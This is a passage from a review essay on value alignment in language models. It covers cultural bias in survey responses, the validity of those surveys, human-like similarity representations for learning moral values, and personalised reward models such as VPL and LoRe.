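Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked five GPT models to answer the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map described earlier as an average human being would. They then placed the models' answers on the map with those of 107 countries and territories. GPT-4o was 0.20 map units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan, and its average distance from a country was 2.42. All five models leaned towards self-expression values.

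Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, found a similar pattern in psychological tasks. Models performed most like people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies, and the resemblance fell with distance from those societies (r = −0.70). MacAndrew (2026), in *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?*, reports that the researchers also compared ChatGPT's survey answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. ChatGPT's answers were closest to those from Germany, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. Atari told MacAndrew that newer models and a Spanish translation gave much the same result.

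Later studies mostly find a Western lean too, but they disagree on the details. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), models that answered as a "typical person" gave answers similar to those of Catholic rather than Protestant countries in Europe, and their answers again varied much less than people's. In *Whose Values Prevail?*, Qi, Papyshev and colleagues found that models were biased towards WEIRD populations but also represented East Asia and Russia relatively well. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found that one model's moral judgements differed across the several languages they tested, but still matched WEIRD countries best.

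Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested four newer models: Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They asked 101 questions from the WVS and measured the gap between each model's answer and the distribution of human answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' answers to the plain English questions were 0.31 to 0.36 away from the answers of people who shared a survey language. Asking the questions in that language narrowed the gap slightly for Gemini and widened it slightly for the other three.

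A gap of that size is hard to interpret, because the researchers compared a single answer with a whole population. If people are spread evenly over four ordered options, even the best single answer is 0.33 away from them on average. So the gap reflects both how far the model's values are from the centre of the population's and the fact that the model gives one answer where people give several.

### Do surveys measure a model's values at all?

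People's survey answers are somewhat sensitive to wording, but models' answers can be so sensitive that it isn't clear what they measure. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) put 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA to five leading models of the time, reversing the order of the options or asking for an option's number instead of its text. Neither change affects the meaning, but both often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reversing the options could therefore easily make a model's answers resemble those of a different country.

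Forced choices can also create apparent values. Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between saving people in one country and saving people in another, and reported that it valued human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison with and without a neutral option. GPT-4o favoured some countries when it had to pick one, but chose "no preference" for every pair when it could. The ranking of countries therefore can't be taken as a settled fact about the model. The result doesn't prove that the model is impartial either, since a model that has learned which answer sounds acceptable would also pick the neutral option.

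Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models which of two values mattered more, and allowed them to answer that the two were equal or that it depends. Between 48% and 100% of each model's answers were neutral. The team also ranked each model's values by its choices in 3,000 dilemmas and compared this ranking with the one from its stated answers. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when the model had to pick a value every time, and about 0.7 when it could stay neutral on the direct questions. So a model's strong stated preferences may help predict its choices, while the weak ones are mostly noise. But when models could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because few clear choices remained.

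Refusals remove some of the most informative questions. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated Tao and colleagues' map exercise with 12 models. Llama 3.1 8B always refused to say whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable, and AceGPT, a model designed for Arabic speakers, refused to answer on national pride. Neither could be placed on the map, which needs all ten answers. Questions like these account for much of the separation between countries, so losing them removes more information than losing answers at random would. Some of the map's other questions fit models badly because they ask about experience, such as how happy the respondent is. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) points out that several WVS questions are more about people's experiences than their values.

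Nguyen and Ahmad then measured how much of the variation in answers was noise. For each model and question, they added the variation across ten repeats to the variation across 30 wordings of the instructions, and divided the sum by how much the models differed from one another. The noise was larger than the differences between models in 49 of the 117 cases they could measure. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 map units, about the same as GPT-4o's average distance from a country in Tao and colleagues' study. At the other extreme, Qwen2.5 3B moved by at most 0.11 units. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings, though its answers had a standard deviation of only 1.23 points on a ten-point scale.

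These results undermine comparisons between models more than they undermine the finding of a shared lean. Nguyen and Ahmad's measure tests whether one model can be told apart from the others. If all 12 models gave nearly the same Western answer, the measure would mostly reflect noise, even though the lean was real. Under neutral instructions, all ten models they could place on the map fell in its self-expression half, including four developed in China. Most were small, with under ten billion parameters, and the researchers asked everything in English, so this is weaker evidence about large models in other languages.

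*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) provides similar evidence from outside the study of culture. It compared models' descriptions of their own behaviour with how they then behaved. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did (0.35 compared with 0.24). A model's description of itself seems to describe mostly AI models in general, so a survey is more likely to detect what models have in common than what distinguishes one of them.

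### Testing advice instead

Researchers can avoid these problems by studying the advice models give instead of surveying them. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage or an eldest child moving abroad. Nearly all the prompts hinted at where the user lived, through the language, a sentence naming the country, or both. None of the models refused to answer. Two other language models scored each piece of advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). Across ten countries, the advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than WVS answers from the same country, and the gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points.

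That average depends on putting advice scores and survey answers on the same scale, which is questionable. For example, the benchmark for the arranged-marriage dilemma was each country's attitude to divorce. The two scoring models' ratings also correlated only moderately (0.575).

Differences between countries are also hard to interpret. Japan was the only country where the advice was less individualist than the survey, by 0.43 points, and Jeripity Venkata takes this as a sign that the models have learned an outdated stereotype of Japan. But Japan also had the most individualist survey score of the ten countries. If the models gave everyone the same moderately individualist advice, Nigeria would still show a large positive gap and Japan could easily show a negative one.

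The gap between the models and the survey answers varied by topic. The models leaned furthest towards individualism on women's careers after marriage and on arranged marriage, by about 1.8 points each. On whether to challenge a manager, they were slightly more deferential than the survey answers, by 0.26 points. A single label such as "individualist" therefore describes them poorly, and a survey limited to family life would have missed the difference.

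Models generally lean towards Western values on family, gender and self-expression. This finding seems fairly well established, because the lean appears across different models and instructions, and also in advice, where users don't ask for the model's opinion. The finding that models give a narrower range of answers than people do also seems fairly well established. A model's exact position on a cultural map, rankings of models by culture, and preferences that appear only when a model is forced to choose are not well established.

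It is less clear how much of the lean comes from pooled choices. Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of RLHF training and, to their surprise, found no strong effect on whose opinions the model's answers resembled. Agarwal and colleagues cite evidence that models built for a particular region can be fluent in its language and still reflect American values. Both findings suggest that much of the lean could come from the text models learn from before anyone rates their answers. If so, recruiting a more representative group of raters may not remove it. Nor would it solve the problem with the formula, since a perfectly representative sample that split 55 to 45 over A, B and C would still produce a model that favours B.

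## Does a human-like representation help a model learn values?

The example of Ana and Chloe showed that a model's guess about how a user would score a new act depends on the model's similarity matrix. Wynn and colleagues argue that a matrix closer to people's leads to better guesses and less harm while the model is still learning. They support this with a simple theory, simulations and an experiment using human judgments.

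### Predicting a new score from known ones

The theory involves a teacher, who scores acts, and a student, who predicts the teacher's scores for new acts. Each has a similarity matrix. The student uses Gaussian process regression, a standard statistical method that gives known acts more weight the more they resemble the new one. A second known act adds little information if it is nearly the same as the first. An act that resembles none of the known ones gets a predicted score of 0.

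Suppose the student knows the scores y0 and y1 of two acts, and a new act is equally similar to both. The predicted score for the new act is then

c_g(y0 + y1) / (s² + c_p),

where c_g is the new act's similarity to each known act, c_p is the similarity between the two known acts, and s² is the similarity of any act to itself.

For example, suppose someone scores taking a colleague's lunch at −2 and taking office pens at −1, and the new act is taking a hotel towel. With s² = 1, the predictions are:

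| The student's matrix | c_g | c_p | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the teacher's | 0.5 | 0.2 | −1.25 |
| Towel seems less like the other two thefts | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.25 |
| Lunch and pens seem more alike | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.94 |

In both of the lower rows, the student misjudges a similarity by 0.4. The prediction shifts by 1 point when the error is in how the towel relates to the known thefts, but by only 0.31 when it is in how the known thefts relate to each other. As long as no similarity is negative, an error in c_g always shifts the prediction more than an equal error in c_p. Wynn and colleagues reach the same conclusion for any number of acts, but assume that all known acts are equally similar to one another and that every new act is equally similar to all the known ones.

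This assumption excludes people like Chloe, who differs from Ana in which known act she thinks the gift resembles. The theory's general formula for two known acts does cover her. With s² = 1, it is

[c0(y0 − c_p·y1) + c1(y1 − c_p·y0)] / (1 − c_p²),

where c0 and c1 are the new act's similarities to each of the known acts. Ana and Chloe both score refusing the bribe at +3 and refusing overtime at −2. From these scores, Ana's matrix predicts about +2.1 for refusing the gift, and Chloe's predicts about −1.8. (Chloe's real score is −1, so her own matrix overshoots but gets the sign right.) The simplified formula can hide such errors completely. If the two known scores are +2 and −2, it predicts 0 whatever the similarities are, so a bad matrix appears to do no damage.

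To connect these errors to an overall alignment score, Wynn and colleagues treat the entries of each matrix as independent random numbers with a mean of zero and the same spread. The typical gap between matching entries is then proportional to √(2(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between the two matrices. As ρ falls from 1 to 0.9, the gap grows from 0 to 0.45 standard deviations, but a further fall to 0.8 increases it only to 0.63. If this is right, even a small departure from a person's matrix has a fairly large effect. But real similarities aren't independent, since two acts that both closely resemble a third must also resemble each other to some extent.

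The theory also measures a student's error against the predictions of a student who has the teacher's matrix, rather than against the teacher's actual scores. It therefore shows that a misaligned student's predictions will differ from an aligned student's, but not that the aligned student's predictions are accurate. They are accurate only if people give similar scores to acts they consider similar, which has to be tested empirically.

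### Simulated learners

In the simulations, each of 50 imaginary acts had a morality score between −3 and 3. At each step, the learner picked one of ten randomly chosen acts and received its score plus some noise, a setup known as a multi-armed bandit problem. A learner with a good matrix can learn to avoid a whole family of acts from one bad outcome. Wynn and colleagues give the example of a household robot that is penalised for stealing candy. The robot should then avoid similar harmful acts without trying each one first.

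The researchers computed the ideal matrix from the morality scores, so two acts counted as similar if their scores were close. They then corrupted it by replacing the scores of up to 50 acts with random ones and recalculating the similarities. Over more than 2,300 runs with three types of learner, alignment with the ideal matrix correlated with the average reward at 0.65 to 0.75 and with the number of immoral acts at −0.70 to −0.80. Below a certain level of alignment, the learners did worse than a baseline that ignored similarity and learned about each act separately.

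The simulation results are unsurprising, because the ideal matrix already contained the answers. The simulations also can't separate a difference in representation from a difference in valuation, because when similarity means having close scores, nearly any change in someone's scores also changes their matrix.

### Fifty acts and ten values

The experiment with human judgments avoids this problem because people rated similarity and value separately. Wynn and colleagues took 50 situations from the justice category of ETHICS, a dataset of moral judgments, and rewrote each one as an act. The acts include stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper, refusing to pay a taxi driver after the ride, and asking a police officer for directions.

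The researchers recruited 400 people online. Half rated the similarity of pairs of acts from 0 to 100, and each person judged 140 of the 1,225 possible pairs. Each person in the other half rated the acts from 0 to 100 on one of ten values, with 20 people per value. The researchers averaged the answers to get one human similarity matrix and a list of scores for each value.

The team also obtained matrices from 20 language models. Sixteen were embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers, and the team measured the distances between these lists. The other four were GPT models, which the team asked to rate how related each pair of acts was. Alignment with the human matrix ranged from 0.063 to 0.396, with GPT-4 the highest. Asking about relatedness may have lowered the GPT models' scores a little, since paying a taxi driver and refusing to pay one are closely related, but few people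 would call them similar.

The researchers then gave each matrix to a simple learning algorithm. For 1,000 steps, the algorithm chose only among 25 of the acts and learned from the scores it received. It then chose among the other 25 without feedback. The researchers ran this 100 times per matrix. The table gives the Spearman correlations between alignment and average reward. In the last two columns, alignment is calculated from only some of the pairs.

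| Value | While learning, all pairs | New acts, all pairs | New acts, pairs of known acts | New acts, pairs of a known and a new act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.360 | 0.631 | 0.497 | 0.770 |
| Integrity | 0.230 | 0.610 | 0.526 | 0.771 |
| Loyalty | 0.350 | 0.598 | 0.446 | 0.747 |
| Social status | 0.131 | 0.550 | 0.418 | 0.732 |
| Compassion | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.537 | 0.691 |
| Popularity | 0.235 | 0.453 | 0.403 | 0.623 |
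| Honesty | 0.075 | 0.405 | 0.347 | 0.601 |
| Fairness | 0.150 | 0.353 | 0.345 | 0.573 |
| Enjoyability | 0.311 | 0.225 | 0.274 | 0.496 |
| Difficulty | 0.130 | −0.241 | −0.475 | −0.063 |

On new acts, rewards were higher with better-aligned matrices for nine of the ten values. For those nine, the correlation between alignment and reward was also higher for pairs of one known and one new act than for pairs of two known acts, as the theory predicts.

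The claim about safety needs a qualification. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, learners with better-aligned matrices took slightly more bad acts (those scoring below 50) while learning, with correlations between 0.095 and 0.218. Wynn and colleagues found that these learners took more acts just below the cutoff but far fewer severely bad ones. On new acts, learners with better-aligned matrices made fewer mistakes for every value except difficulty.

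The study also has less data than its significance levels suggest. A correlation of 0.131 needs hundreds of data points to reach the reported p < 0.0001, so the researchers must have counted each run separately. But all 100 runs for a model use the same matrix, so the evidence really comes from 20 matrices. The models also differ in ways other than alignment. GPT-4 probably understands the sentences better than Doc2Vec, a much older and simpler program that ranked near the bottom, and this could explain some of the difference in rewards.

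Another of the study's tests largely deals with this objection. The researchers averaged each model's matrix with the human one, gradually increasing the weight on the human matrix. Performance improved on every measure for all the models. This is the best evidence in the study, because only the matrix changed. It shows that people's similarity judgments contain information about their values that the models' matrices lack. But a language model might not improve in the same way if developers trained it to be more human-like, since the researchers edited the matrices and not the models.

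They also checked that the human matrix isn't better at everything. In this control, the score to learn was the number of characters in an act's description, and a second matrix counted descriptions of similar length as similar. During learning, the human matrix scored 80.0 points on morality and the length matrix 44.1, but on length the human matrix scored 70.2 and the length matrix 80.4. On new acts, the human matrix again scored higher on morality, by 71.3 to 51.6. It also scored slightly higher on length, by 48.3 to 44.3, which the researchers attribute to a few runs in which the split between known and new acts was bad for the length matrix. Text length is a weak comparison, though, and a harder test would use a matrix that organises the acts sensibly but not as people do.

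### The exception of difficulty

Alignment didn't help with new acts for one of the ten values, how challenging an act is. The correlations were −0.241 for all pairs, −0.475 for pairs of known acts and −0.063 for pairs of a known and a new act. Wynn and colleagues report that alignment had no statistically significant effect on how well the learners generalised on this value. But they count a correlation of 0.225 for enjoyability as significant, and −0.241 would be too if it comes from the same number of runs. Matrices closer to the human one therefore seem to have done somewhat worse.

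The researchers suspect that difficulty depends on a person's own abilities, so the average rating doesn't reflect a shared notion of it. They suggest that alignment with a particular individual might help with such values. This is plausible, but it doesn't fit well with their control experiment. On new acts, the human matrix scored 66.2 points for difficulty and the length matrix scored 42.6. That gap of 23.6 points is wider than the 19.7-point gap for morality, so the average person's similarities do seem to contain information about average difficulty.

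Another possibility is that the more human-like models were closer to people in ways that have little to do with difficulty. An alignment score summarises a whole matrix, so it can rise even if the model gets no better at the distinctions a particular value depends on. If so, overall alignment would be a poor guide for users whose values depend on a distinction that most people ignore.

### Chatbots near the ceiling

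The learners so far were simple algorithms with a fixed matrix. Wynn and colleagues also had nine chat models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3, play the same game through text. The prompt listed the acts a model had already chosen, with their rewards, and offered ten options. The models hardly needed to learn, since the worst averaged 2.9 immoral acts and most averaged less than one. Alignment correlated only weakly with average reward (0.1) and the number of immoral acts (−0.16).

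The researchers presume that the chatbots had already picked up common moral judgments during training, so the test can't show whether alignment helps a chatbot learn. It does show that a chatbot can do well without close alignment. GPT-4 made very few mistakes even though its matrix had a correlation of just 0.396 with the human one. All nine models are now more than two years old, and newer ones would presumably leave even less room for improvement.

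A more informative test would use scores that a chatbot can't guess. Ben thinks refusing a bribe is very bad, so a chatbot that relied on what most people think would start out wrong and have to learn from his answers. An experiment with people like him could show whether language models benefit from a human-like matrix as simple algorithms do.

### An average of 400 people

The scores and similarities in this study are averages over English-speaking internet users in the United States. Some of the acts are also distinctly American, such as demanding hot dogs from Chipotle, a Mexican restaurant chain. Wynn and colleagues acknowledge that the judgments don't represent all perspectives and warn against using the dataset to decide whether a model is moral.

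Nobody can reanalyse the data for individuals either. Each person in the similarity survey judged only about 11% of the pairs, so no participant has a complete matrix. A different group rated the values, so no participant provided both similarities and scores. The study therefore can't show whether a person's values are easier to learn from their own matrix than from an average one, which a developer would need to know before asking users for similarity judgments.

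Averaging could bias the result in either direction. It removes people's inconsistencies from both sets of ratings, which would make the link between similarity and value look stronger than it is for any one person. But it also removes stable individual differences. If people who group acts unusually also score them unusually, a person's own matrix might predict their scores better than the averages suggest. To find out, researchers would have to collect similarity and value judgments from the same people, then compare predictions from each person's own matrix, the average matrix and a stranger's matrix.

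### Earlier evidence from pictures and mazes

The idea that a human-like representation makes learning more efficient came from research on images. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, imagine that Alice sees a new object and describes it to Bob by answering questions such as "Is it closer to the cat or to the chair?" Bob uses her answers to place the object in his own representation. If a fraction ε of her answers are wrong from Bob's point of view, each answer is worth

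1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of information. With 10% of answers wrong, Bob needs about 1.9 times as many as he would if they agreed perfectly. With 30% wrong he needs more than eight times as many, and with 50% wrong the answers are useless. Beyond that point they become useful again, because if Bob knows that most answers are wrong he can reverse them all. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped relationship, in which learners with medium alignment do worst.

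To test this, Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision models with more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. The models then sorted pictures into 100 categories after seeing between 1 and 80 examples of each. The most human-like models did best, and the least human-like ones did better than those in the middle. Alignment with the human judgments predicted about 20% of the variance in performance when models saw one example per category. They conclude that human-likeness is often "a sufficient, but not necessary, condition" for learning from little data.

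The theory may not correctly explain why the least aligned models did well. Its explanation requires their similarities to be systematically the reverse of people's, but a model could also score low on alignment because it organises pictures in some other useful way. Wynn and colleagues' theory also doesn't predict the U-shape, because its student can't learn to reverse a misleading matrix.

The relationship was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the pictures used to measure alignment. A model that matches people's similarity judgments about animals may therefore not match their judgments about moral acts. Sucholutsky and Griffiths also point out that a large group's average similarity judgments may not represent any of its members, and they call for work on individual differences.

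A correlation across 491 models can't show that alignment causes better learning, but a later experiment changed the alignment directly. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, adjusted one vision model to predict which of three pictures people would pick as the odd one out. They used it to generate many artificial judgments and trained other vision models on them. One of these models had placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar colours and textures, but after the training it placed them near other animals. When given one example per category, the retrained models performed better than the originals in 32 of 40 tests.

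Fitting a model to human judgments doesn't guarantee that it represents things as people do. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) adjusted 20 vision models to predict human choices, then had each model generate artificial choices. They refitted all 20 models to these choices and checked whether the model that had produced them predicted them best. Even with millions of choices, it did so less than 80% of the time, because the adjustment lets quite different models make similar predictions. Wynn and colleagues compared matrices without such fitting, so this problem doesn't affect their alignment scores. It could be serious for anyone who fits a flexible model to the few answers that one user is willing to give.

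A model can also misread people's values if it misunderstands how they see a situation. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. She could reach the bakery's courtyard through an unlocked building, but she doesn't know it's unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes that she knows all the routes will conclude that she prefers fast food.

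The researchers turned this into a maze task. Simulated walkers chose between two goals, and some didn't know they could pass through certain squares. In the hardest case, the walker reached her preferred goal in only one of three mazes. A program that inferred only her preferences confidently got them wrong, while a program that also inferred which routes she knew about got them right. The team gave the same task to 100 people, and 70% were right in the hardest case, compared with 98–99% in the other three. People's answers correlated more closely with those of the program that inferred both (0.970) than with those of the other (0.757), but these figures come from only four cases.

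Alice's problem differs from Chloe's. Alice lacks a fact and would go to the bakery if someone told her about the unlocked building, whereas no missing information would make Chloe group the acts as Ana does. The maze study supports the general point that a model can misread people's values by misreading how they see a situation, but it isn't direct evidence about similarity.

A later paper, *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024), argues that people and AI systems must align their concepts before anyone can try to align their values. The results on moral acts support a weaker claim. Wynn and colleagues describe representational alignment as helpful but not sufficient, and GPT-4's performance suggests that close alignment isn't necessary either, at least for learning widely shared moral judgments.

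### Shared representations with personal preferences

Roboticists have tried something closer to personalisation. In *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), people picked the two most similar of three robot arm movements. A program pooled their answers to learn which features of a movement matter, such as its distance from a laptop. It then learned each person's preferences in terms of these shared features. This method would suit Ana and Ben, who agree on which things are similar but score them differently.

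The method clearly outperformed the alternatives in simulation. With real users the improvement was statistically significant but much smaller, partly because people found the movements hard to compare. Some also struggled to weigh one feature against another. Bobu and colleagues suspect that similarity answers are not entirely independent of preferences. The same concern arose with people's judgments of politicians.

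*What Matters to You?* (2023) describes a method that uses the end user's own feedback to adjust how a robot represents what it sees, rather than assuming that the robot and user already share a representation. The robot then uses the adjusted representation to learn the user's preferences. In the experiments, the method needed relatively little feedback to produce behaviour that users would prefer. The tasks were physical ones, such as moving objects, so the experiments didn't directly test moral values.

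### Changing a language model's moral similarities

*Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (Li, Teng and colleagues, September 2026) is the closest extension to language models. It uses 251,334 crowdsourced judgments, each of which assigns an everyday act to a moral category, such as care, harm, loyalty or betrayal, and indicates how strongly the act belongs there. The paper finds that the activations of 23 language models preserved these categories only weakly. In 18 of the models, for instance, the representations of a typical example of care and a typical example of harm pointed in broadly similar directions.

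They then trained four models on the same judgments in two ways. One method changed only the internal similarities, moving acts with similar moral judgments closer together in the activations. The other was direct preference optimization, a common method that trains a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones.

Training on similarities raised the match between the models' matrices and the human one from about 0.05 to between 0.24 and 0.28, but it improved the models' explicit moral judgments only slightly or not at all. Training on answers raised the models' accuracy on moral judgments to around 0.69–0.78 but hardly changed their internal similarities. This supports the worry, raised earlier about RLHF, that a model can learn to give the right answers without changing how it represents the acts.

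Changing the similarities generally made the models harder to trick into harmful behaviour, while training on answers made them easier to trick. It also raised all four models' scores on a Chinese-language test of values, whereas training on answers lowered all four. Moral similarities may therefore carry over to new languages better than learned answers do, although this is only one test.

The study's relevance to personal values is limited in three ways. First, Li and colleagues calculated the similarity between acts from the moral judgments instead of asking people how similar the acts were, so two people who grouped acts identically but judged them differently could have different similarity matrices. Second, they didn't test whether the retrained models could learn a new person's values from fewer examples, which is the benefit that Wynn and colleagues' theory predicts. Third, they pooled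 the judgments into a single standard, though they note that moral categories can vary between cultures and say their method could use a particular culture's categories instead.

### Individual differences in faces and art

Some evidence suggests that a model can infer how an individual judges things from a few of their answers, but this evidence does not cover judgments of moral acts. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) analysed ten datasets in which about 20,000 people judged faces, artworks, photographs or jokes. In one dataset, 1,682 people arranged faces on a screen so that those with similar personalities were close together. Predictions based on the average person had a correlation of 0.295 with the distances in a participant's held-out arrangements. Adjusting the predictions to the individual raised the correlation to 0.338, a reliable but small improvement.

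The study also examined what form the differences take. For faces, people seemed to use the same dimensions in the same direction and to vary only in how much weight they gave each one. Chloe could be described this way, as giving more weight to whether she owes a person something and less to whether the act involves a present. For artworks, some people reversed a dimension. In one sample, most people preferred figurative to abstract art, but 28% preferred abstract. Tastes varied continuously across the midpoint, with no separate group of abstract-art lovers. A model that could only strengthen or weaken the average person's preferences would get the direction wrong for that 28%.

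Such reversals were much rarer among 129 university students in Japan and China who rated some of the same artworks. With 100 ratings per person, adjusting to the individual raised the correlation by only 0.028, compared with 0.123 in the original sample. Culture, age, recruitment or the rating scale might explain the difference, and Higashi says that comparing two samples can't separate them. How much a model gains from fitting individuals may therefore depend on who they are, even when they judge the same artworks.

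## Can a model learn one person's values from a few of their choices?

Some of Higashi's participants rated 100 artworks each, but chatbot users provide far less information. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* that the average participant in PRISM, the dataset of chatbot conversations described earlier, had only 5.7 conversations. A reward model trained from scratch on so little data would memorise the person's few choices and predict new ones badly. Adding everyone else's choices to the training data would make the model learn averaged values again.

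Most current methods learn a person's values in two steps. They use many people's choices to learn which features of an answer people care about, then use one person's choices to learn how much that person cares about each feature. The first step is hard, but developers only have to do it once. The second may require learning just a handful of numbers per person. According to *PerSPL* (2026), developers deliberately keep this count small so that tens of choices are enough.

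### Shared features and personal weights

The reward-feature model of Barreto and colleagues is the simplest version. It gives answer y to prompt x the following score for person h:

r_h(x, y) = w_h1·φ_1(x, y) + w_h2·φ_2(x, y) + … + w_hd·φ_d(x, y)

Each φ is a feature that the model measures the same way for everybody. Each w is the person's own weight for that feature, positive if they like it and negative if they dislike it. As before, the Bradley-Terry formula turns these scores into choice probabilities.

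Suppose the only features are frankness and deference, and Chloe wants to tell her manager that his plan has a mistake. She sees four pairs of drafts and picks one from each pair. The numbers in brackets are a draft's frankness and deference.

| Draft A | Draft B | Chloe picks | What follows about her weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.5) | (0.3, 0.5) | A | She likes frankness |
| (0.5, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.8) | B | She likes deference |
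| (0.9, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.8) | B | Deference counts at least 0.67 times as much as frankness |
| (0.9, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.7) | A | Deference counts at most twice as much as frankness |

These choices are already enough to predict Chloe's preference in many new pairs. If one draft is 0.7 points franker than another and only 0.2 points less deferential, she should prefer it. If it is 0.5 points franker and 0.5 points less deferential, her choices so far don't determine which she would prefer, so that would be a good pair to show her next. Because people sometimes choose by mistake, the model uses logistic regression, a standard method that finds the weights under which the person's choices are most probable, rather than treating each choice as a strict limit.

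Nobody has to name the features in advance. In the first stage of training, the program adjusts the features and all the raters' weights together until they predict the raters' choices. The training data must show which choices came from the same rater, but not who the rater is. In the second stage, the features stay fixed and the program fits only the new user's weights to that user's choices. This calculation is easy and could run on the user's own device.

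The error bound mentioned earlier shows how much more it helps to add raters than to add choices from the same raters. Leaving out a constant and some smaller terms, the bound for m raters making n choices each is proportional to

√((within/n + between)/m),

where "within" is how much the model's error varies between one rater's choices, and "between" is how much its average error varies between raters. Suppose both equal 1. With 100 raters making ten choices each, the result is 0.105. Even an unlimited number of choices from the same 100 raters would only reduce it to 0.100, whereas 1,000 raters making one choice each would reduce it to 0.045.

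For a fixed budget, the bound is therefore lowest when developers ask each rater only once. But it covers only the gap between error on the training data and error on new data. With one choice per rater, a program could hardly learn which preferences tend to go together in one person, so in practice developers need several choices from each of many raters.

The main experiments used simulated raters. Barreto and colleagues defined 13 measurable features of a text, such as its length and its number of adverbs, and each rater either liked or disliked each feature, which allows 8,192 different raters. The model had to learn useful features for itself. After seeing ten choices from each of 500 raters who were not in the training data, it predicted about 70% of their other choices correctly. With 30 choices it adapted well, and further choices helped only slightly. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two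 models from 2024, did no better than chance when given the same ten choices in a prompt, though newer models might do better. The experiments also tested preferences about features such as adverb count, which are not values.

The researchers also took a reward model trained on pooled choices and refitted only its final layer to each new rater. With ten choices, the refitted model did no better than one that ignored the rater's identity. They conclude that features learned without distinguishing raters can't capture how raters differ. This makes sense, because if half the raters like adverbs and half dislike them, pooled training does little to make a model represent adverbs. But the final layer also had far more weights to fit than the reward-feature model did, so ten choices may have been too few.

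### A hidden vector or a mix of basic scores

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes variational preference learning (VPL), which replaces the fitting step with a second network. This network takes a few of a user's choices and summarises them in a hidden vector, a list of numbers that represents the user. The reward model then uses the vector as an extra input whenever it scores an answer. The network produces a range of likely vectors rather than one, which shows how uncertain its estimate of the user is. Developers can use this uncertainty to pick the most informative questions. In simulated robot tasks, choosing questions this way gave the same performance with half as many questions.

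For language models, Poddar and colleagues simulated types of user who each always preferred the response that was better on one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. With two types, VPL predicted about 75% of choices correctly, compared with 50% for a pooled model. With four types, the figures were 61.49% and 53.48%. The pooled model scored low partly because the researchers had removed the pairs of responses on which all the types agreed. VPL inferred each user's vector from two to eight of their answers to a fixed set of questions, and it still beat the pooled model when a quarter of those answers were flipped. But the test users were of the same types as the training users, so these results don't show how well VPL would predict the choices of a new type of user.

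*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), short for low-rank reward modeling, is closer to the reward-feature model. It learns a small set of basic reward functions, each of which scores every answer, and mixes them with different weights for each user. Barreto and colleagues say the architecture is the same as theirs, but LoRe's weights, unlike theirs, can't be negative and must add up to 1. If one basic function captures Ana's values, LoRe can't represent Ben's opposite values by giving that function a negative weight, so the set must include another function that captures his.

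Bose and colleagues compared LoRe with VPL and a pooled model on people who were not in the training data:

| Data | New people | Choices from each | Pooled model | VPL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse version | 1,000 simulated users | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
| Reddit TL;DR (summaries of posts) | 20 real annotators | 50 | 60.0% | 62.1% | 66.2% |
| PRISM | 643 real chatbot users | about 4 | 61.0% | 58.2% | 71.0% |

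PRISM is the most informative of these because it uses real people and has very few choices from each. VPL scored 64.6% on people it had been trained on but did worse than the pooled model on new ones, which suggests overfitting. LoRe scored 71.0% on both groups. Its accuracy on new people also rose steadily as they supplied more examples, so the personal weights seem to contribute. The PersonalLLM result is weaker evidence because the simulated users' preferences are weighted mixes of ten existing reward models, which makes LoRe's central assumption true of them by design.

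It is less clear whether LoRe learned anybody's values. Yao and colleagues found that when PRISM participants explained their choices, most mentioned helpfulness and few mentioned values. A user's weights could mostly reflect a taste for long or detailed answers. A model could then predict which answers Ana will like but not what she thinks of bribes.

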